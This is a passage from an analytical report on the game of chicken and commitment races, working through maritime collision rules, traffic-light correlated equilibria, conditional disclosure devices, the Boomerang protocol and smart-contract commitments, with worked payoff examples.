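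The policy's value therefore depends on how accurate her initial estimates are. If there are really 5 would-be committers and 20 helpless drivers in every 1,000, it loses her 11 points instead of gaining her 24. Experience would not easily correct those estimates, because she would meet only helpless drivers whether her policy had deterred every would-be committer or there had never been any. To find out which was true, she would have to stop resisting for long enough that other drivers noticed.

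Another objection in the comments is that the threatener can reason in the same way. Just as A wants to resist whatever B does so that he won't commit, B wants to commit whatever A does so that she won't resist. If A resists exactly 1 time in 11 and B commits anyway, he averages 0, the same as if he had never tried, while she averages −1.82, so she has more reason than he does to abandon her policy. Each could try to fix a policy before considering the other's, which is another form of the commitment race. The commenter grants that targets might gain an advantage by cooperating with one another, but thinks other considerations could favour the threateners.

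It is also uncertain whether logical decision theory recommends Samin's rule. One reader asked for a formal version from which his results would follow, and another recalled Yudkowsky saying about a year earlier that this was an open problem.

### Boulders and people who act like boulders

Samin recommends the same response even to "a stone with 'Threat' written on it", an opponent whose behaviour doesn't seem to depend on what others will do. He adds that someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs should refuse to give in.

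A reader objected that you should obviously swerve if a boulder is rolling towards your car, even though you don't know its payoffs. You should also swerve for a charging animal that can't reason about your policy. But if you swerve for boulders and animals, other people have an incentive to look like them, or to avoid thinking about your policy at all.

Samin replied that by a stone he had meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game with known payoffs. His agents would swerve for a natural boulder, because doing so wouldn't cause anyone to send more, but not for a boulder that somebody had created to make people swerve. The second kind would include a person who made himself into a boulder because he expected some drivers to yield, even if he had never thought about these particular agents. Another commenter argued that someone who turns himself into a rock for one encounter and enjoys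 the benefits afterwards is still an agent, and so is someone who sends a rock in his own place.

This distinction also explains why the rule doesn't apply to every unpleasant consequence. A bank that repossesses houses when borrowers stop paying is protecting its money, and would do so even if repossession never persuaded anyone to pay. Refusing to give in wouldn't remove the bank's reason to repossess.

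These replies apply if A knows how the boulder got there. They don't help her much when she can't tell, which was the difficulty the reader had raised. If people can turn into animals and nobody can distinguish them from real ones, Samin again suggests resisting some of the time, which brings back the expected loss of 0.82 for each real animal. The commenter who defended him answered that deception is part of the game and isn't a special problem for logical decision theory. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether A should swerve.

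Even an imperfect way of identifying helpless drivers would reduce her losses. Suppose she recognizes 80 per cent of them but also mistakes 20 per cent of deliberate committers for helpless drivers. She yields to everyone who looks helpless. To keep commitment unprofitable, she now has to go straight against everyone else 11.4 per cent of the time, because she yields to the committers she misidentifies. But only the fifth of helpless drivers she fails to recognize face this risk. On average, a helpless driver's chance of a crash falls from 9 to 2.3 per cent, and her expected loss against each falls from 0.82 to 0.20.

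The improvement depends on how much more often helpless drivers pass the test than committers do. If both groups pass equally often, she gains nothing from it. If more than 10 committers in 11 can pass, she can't deter them even by going straight against everyone who fails.

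## Ways to show who can still turn aside

If a ship's rudder jams at night, her crew must show two red lights, one above the other. By day they hoist two black balls instead. The *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* define such a ship as a "vessel not under command", meaning that some exceptional circumstance prevents her from manoeuvring as the rules require, so she can't keep out of anyone's way. The lights mean that other ships have to go round her, and they aren't a distress signal.

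### The rules at sea

A ship under engine power must keep clear of vessels that are sailing, fishing, restricted by their work (such as dredgers and cable layers), or not under command. Sailing vessels give way to fishing vessels, and both give way to ships that are restricted or not under command. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) described these last two classes as having the highest priority when it explained the new rules to American mariners.

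If two ships under engine power can both manoeuvre, their positions determine what each must do. When their courses cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side gives way. When they meet head-on, both turn to starboard.

The ship with the right of way must keep its course and speed so that the other ship's crew can predict where it will be. But it may turn as soon as the other ship is clearly not taking proper action. Once the two are so close that the other ship can't prevent a collision alone, the ship with the right of way must do whatever will best help to avoid one.

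| Rule | What it changes in chicken |
|---|---|
| Two red lights or two balls | A learns that B is helpless |
| Precedence by type and position | Both know in advance which of them will swerve |
| Both turn to starboard when head-on | Both expect both to swerve |
| Turns must be early and large | A can see in time that B is swerving |
| At least five short blasts when in doubt | A can alert B while she can still steer |
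| The ship with right of way must finally act | A may not throw away her wheel |

The signals still have to arrive early enough for the other side to react. On a ship 50 metres or longer, the red lights must be visible from 3 nautical miles away. Two ships heading toward each other, both at 15 knots, close that distance in 6 minutes. Boats under 12 metres generally needn't show the lights at all, so their absence doesn't prove that a small boat can steer.

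In fog, a ship not under command sounds one long blast and two short ones. Sailing and fishing vessels use the same signal, so it doesn't identify a helpless ship. The rules allow for this by applying the order of precedence only to ships in sight of each other. A crew that hears a fog signal ahead must slow their ship to the minimum speed at which she can hold her course, unless they have established there is no risk of collision.

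### False signals and small stakes

A crew can gain a little by showing the two red lights when nothing is wrong, since other ships will go around their ship. The regulations forbid showing any light at night that someone could mistake for a prescribed one. They bind ships of the countries that have ratified them. NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, the American government's edition, cites the penalties in federal law.

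Some crews show the "not under command" (NUC) signal even though their ships can still manoeuvre. The Nautical Institute's *Misuse of NUC Signals* describes ships that show it while drifting off a port to wait for orders. *Not Under Command*, by Salinas, Peña and colleagues, discusses ships that broadcast this status by radio near ports. When asked what is wrong with their engines or steering, the crews often answer that they are just drifting or waiting for a pilot. A mariner complained to CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme, about ships that repeatedly drifted within 3 miles of the coast while showing the signal. He doubted that their owners would allow this if the ships were really disabled. These complaints don't show how common the practice is.

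The crews admit the truth when asked, but a driver in chicken who had faked a steering failure would not, because he has much more to lose. Cannell (1981), in *Collision Avoidance as a Game of Co-ordination*, treats ships as players whose main problem is to choose matching actions. Suppose a ship gains only 0.01 by holding her course while the other turns and loses only 0.01 by turning alone, while a collision is still worth −10. Commitment then makes sense only if the chance that the opponent is locked is at most 0.1 per cent, down from 10 per cent.

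Small stakes also make the law easier to enforce. If the authorities catch 1 false signal in 100, a fine of 1 point cancels the gain of 0.01. With the drivers' payoffs, a driver gains 1 point from a false signal, so the fine would have to be 100 points, ten times the loss from a crash.

The not-under-command signal becomes dangerous when every ship uses it. A reader's letter in the Nautical Institute's *Displaying NUC Lights* describes a hypothetical case in which half a dozen cruise ships, each with two or three thousand passengers, drift close together off a port, and their crews all consider them not under command. The order of precedence doesn't determine which of two such ships should move.

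### A traffic light for chicken

Drivers can also settle who yields by following a signal that both trust. Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Somebody draws a pair of instructions at random, with probabilities that both players know, and shows each player only their own instruction. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys.

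A traffic light is a simple example. It shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. This is like tossing a coin to decide who yields. Both drivers do best to obey, they never crash, and each has an average payoff of 0. At sea, the rule about crossing courses decides who yields without a light, because each captain can see which side the other ship is on.

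Private instructions can sometimes do better than an ordinary traffic light. In a common textbook version of chicken, a driver gets 7 for winning, 2 for swerving alone, 6 if both swerve and 0 for a crash. A light that picks at random which driver yields gives each driver 4.5 on average, and the mixed equilibrium gives 4.67. A referee could instead draw one of three equally likely cards, "both swerve", "A goes" and "B goes", and tell each driver only her own move. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go. She gets 4 on average by obeying and 3.5 by going straight, so she obeys, and the drivers average 5 each. This wouldn't help with the payoffs used so far in this report, because the drivers' combined payoff is the same whether one or both swerve.

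All of this assumes that a driver who sees red can stop. Let q be the chance that he can't. The driver with green then takes the same gamble by going as she would by throwing out her wheel, so she should go only if q is at most 10 per cent. A driver who sees red should always stop if he can, because the other driver is coming whether or not she can steer.

The light can do harm well below that limit. If everyone who can obey it does, there is a crash whenever the driver with red can't stop. A flexible driver gets 1 − 11q on green and −1 on red, which averages −5.5q, compared with −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. So when q is above about 1.8 per cent, the drivers would do better on average without the light, although each still gains by going on green. At 5 per cent, there are five crashes in 100 games with the light and one in the mixed equilibrium.

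The driver with green can avoid most of these crashes by watching the other car, as a ship with the right of way has to. If she notices and avoids 8 out of 10 drivers who fail to stop, going on green is worthwhile until q reaches about 36 per cent. A flexible driver who ran the red light would then average 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, slightly worse than stopping. But if she avoided 9 out of 10, he would average −0.1 and would run it, so police would also be needed to deter drivers who can stop.

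### "Straight, unless you can't swerve"

A could try committing to go straight unless B is unable to swerve. If she could always tell whether he was able to, she would get 1 against a flexible driver and −1 against a helpless one, or 1 − 2q on average. But she needs a test of whether B can swerve that she can finish before her own last chance to do so. She can't rely on asking him, because he has a reason to pretend he can't swerve.

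Suppose that 8 in 10 helpless drivers pass the test, and that 1 flexible driver in 10 also passes and then goes straight. A's average payoff is

(1 − q)(0.9 − 0.1) + q(−0.8 − 2) = 0.8 − 3.6q.

This is better than keeping her options open, which gives her −q, as long as q is below about 31 per cent. The test roughly triples the doubt she can accept. But when q is below 2.7 per cent, she does better to throw out the wheel without testing, because the test lets some flexible drivers win.

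Now suppose B adopts the same rule. If "unable to swerve" covers only mechanical faults, two drivers with working steering both go straight and crash. If it covers anyone who is bound to go straight, the rules become circular, because A swerves exactly when B goes straight and B swerves exactly when A goes straight. The two outcomes that satisfy both rules are the same two equilibria the drivers already had to choose between.

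Other pairs of rules have no solution. Suppose A has to do whatever B does, while B has to do the opposite of whatever A does. If A swerves, B goes straight, so A should have gone straight. But if A goes straight, B swerves, so A should have swerved.

### Disclosing a weakness on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, show how players can avoid this circularity. Each player submits a "device", a rule that determines how she will act and whether she will disclose her private information. Each device checks which devices the others submitted, without first working out what they will do. If all the devices match an agreed set, everyone discloses and carries out the agreed actions. If one player submits a different device, the others punish him and disclose nothing to him.

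They prove that, with suitable devices, every achievable set of average payoffs can result from an equilibrium if each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold her to. In ordinary chicken that minimum is −1, because a driver who can steer can always swerve.

The condition on disclosure is useful when proving one fact would expose another. An earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), gives the example of two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers to divide a territory without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack.

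Suppose the territory is worth 1. Country 2 would win a war with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, so a strong country 2 expects 0.5 from fighting and a weak one 0.2. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong opponent is below 60 per cent, it does best to offer only 0.2, which a weak opponent accepts but a strong one rejects and fights.

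A strong country 2 gains nothing by simply letting the inspectors in, because country 1 would then offer 0.5, no more than country 2 expects from war, and would also attack the weak point. Suppose instead that country 2 discloses only if country 1 has bound itself to give a strong opponent 0.6 and to leave the weak point alone. Country 2 then gets 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would expect from war. A government that has lost control of its army is in a similar position, because proving that it can't comply with a threat also proves that it is easy to attack.

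In this model a player can stay silent but can't lie, which is a strong assumption about a driver who claims that his steering has jammed. If it holds and disclosure does no harm, silence is evidence that a driver can swerve. Suppose 20 drivers in 100 are helpless. If all 20 can prove it, any driver who stays silent must be able to swerve, and A can safely commit against him. If only 12 can prove it, 8 of the 88 silent drivers are helpless, or 9.1 per cent, which is just below her threshold for committing. If only 10 can, the figure is 11.1 per cent and she should not commit.

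Devices that look for an exact match also fail when two sides have written different rules with the same effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe programs that simulate each other and cooperate if the others do. To keep the simulations from continuing forever, each program, like Hutter's learning programs, has a small chance ε of ignoring the others and simply cooperating. An opponent can exploit this by cheating, but if ε is 1 per cent, it can gain at most about 2 per cent of the game's highest payoff. However, the simulations are sure to end only when programs at two levels in a row ignore the others, which takes about 10,100 levels on average. Raising ε to 10 per cent cuts that to 110 levels, still too many for two drivers who are seconds apart, and raises the possible gain from cheating to 23 per cent.

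Each side must also convince the other that the program it has shown is the one in control, and showing the program may reveal the private information it was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of the two programs inspect each other inside a sealed system that outputs only their decisions. They acknowledge that no human institution or AI system had the necessary transparency when they wrote, and that AI systems from developers who hadn't coordinated might not understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

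A helpless driver may be unable to submit a device, and the others will then treat him as having broken the agreement. In chicken they punish this by going straight, which works only on a driver who can swerve.

### A wheel that comes back

The Boomerang protocol is a proposed way to prevent crashes between players who commit at nearly the same time. It relies on a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each commitment arrives. A commitment becomes binding, or "freezes", only after a fixed period. Until then its maker can withdraw it, as if the steering wheel she threw away flew back and gave her a last chance to catch it.

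Each player must choose whether to withdraw before the freeze but can't reveal her decision until afterwards. She sends the system a scrambled version of it, called a hash, which fixes the decision without disclosing it. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes the two properties such a scheme needs: the receiver learns nothing from the first message, and the sender can't change the content before revealing it. The player adds random characters before scrambling, since otherwise an opponent could scramble every likely decision and look for a match. As a further safeguard, anyone who learns her decision early can cancel her commitment.

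Finally, a player's decision can depend on another player's only if the other player's commitment freezes first. This prevents circularity, because two players can't each make their decision depend on the other's.

In the proposal's example, a driver gets 10 for winning, −20 for swerving and −100 for a crash. The cars will meet in 3 minutes, and commitments freeze after 1 minute.

| Time | Event |
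|---|---|
| 0:01 | A commits to going straight |
| 0:02 | B does the same, before he has seen A's commitment |
| 0:53 | B sends a hidden decision to withdraw unless A withdraws |
| 0:55 | A sends a hidden decision not to withdraw |
| 1:01 and 1:02 | The two commitments freeze, A's first |
| 1:04 and 1:07 | B and then A reveal their decisions |

A's commitment becomes binding, B's lapses, and he has nearly two minutes left to swerve. In ordinary chicken they would have crashed.

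For any given decision by A, B's conditional decision leaves him at least as well off as refusing to withdraw. If A withdraws, he still wins and gets 10. If she doesn't, he gets −20 instead of −100. But A has to trust him to choose it. If she thinks there is a chance z that he will go straight regardless, holding firm is worth 10 − 110z to her and withdrawing is worth −20, so she should hold firm only if z is below about 27 per cent.

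An optional fourth rule lets both players improve on this result. At 0:37, B offers to stop, publicly admit defeat and pay A 1 point if she withdraws her commitment. He also lets her earlier decision depend on whether he carries out the offer. She accepts, and A ends up with 11 points instead of 10, while B ends up with −1 instead of −20.

The protocol doesn't end the race, since A wins in the example by being one second faster. It also works only if the players can't easily commit somewhere else. B might throw his actual steering wheel out of the window, or publicly announce his decision and pay a trusted third party to scramble and submit it for him. A reputation for never withdrawing would also help him in later games. If B can't swerve, the waiting period protects A only if she finds out before her commitment freezes.

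### Commitments about commitments

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies commitments that are irrevocable and can depend on the content of other players' commitments. Its main practical example is smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that anyone can read and that, in the paper's model, nobody can alter after they start. It illustrates the danger of such commitments with the British prime minister's letters of last resort, which contain secret orders to submarine commanders in case a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate is supposed to deter an attack, but it would cause one if an enemy could read the letters and had already ordered its own submarines to strike if they called for retaliation.

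Whoever makes the first such commitment generally has the advantage. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make these commitments, in any order. Chicken isn't resilient, because the winner depends on the order. They compare two systems for holding a buyer's payment until delivery and find that only one is resilient. In the other, a seller can use a contract to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that arrived, and so lose a deposit. Checking resilience is computationally hard in general, but it can be done efficiently for two-player games where both players see every move.

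In chicken, A could bind herself to go straight unless B submits a particular contract promising to swerve. This would discourage B from throwing out his steering wheel. But A's commitment depends only on whether B submits that contract, so she would hit him whether he had refused or fainted. If she adds an exception for drivers who can't respond, she again needs a way to tell whether B is unable to respond.

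### What still works when B is helpless

The remedies require different things from the two drivers, and these differences matter most when B can't swerve.

| Remedy | What it needs | Result when B is helpless |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at sea | Lookouts, mostly honest signals, time, and a ship with right of way that can still turn | A goes round him if she notices in time |
| Traffic light | A trusted signal and drivers who can obey it | Crash if he has red and A relies on green |
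| Conditional commitment | A reliable test before A's last chance | Crash if he fails to prove his inability |
| Conditional disclosure | Verifiable facts and compatible devices | Crash if he can't submit a device or disclose |
| Boomerang | A shared clock, a waiting period and no outside commitments | Crash unless A finds out before the freeze |
| Absolute commitment | Readable contracts and certain enforcement | Crash unless the contract has a working exception |

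A helpless driver may still be able to show his condition. If his steering has jammed but he is awake, he can switch on a warning light, take a test or disclose the fault. A driver who has fainted can do none of these, and neither can a government that has lost contact with its own forces. Enforcement doesn't help either, because a fine can't make an unconscious driver steer.

To avoid hitting an opponent who can neither swerve nor signal, A has to notice the danger herself and still be able to turn. Suppose 20 of every 100 opponents can't swerve, and half of those can signal it. If A commits against everyone who doesn't signal, she crashes in 10 games out of 100. If she keeps her steering wheel and avoids 8 of the 10 helpless opponents who can't signal, she crashes in 2. But if she can't swerve either, no rule about who should yield will prevent the collision.
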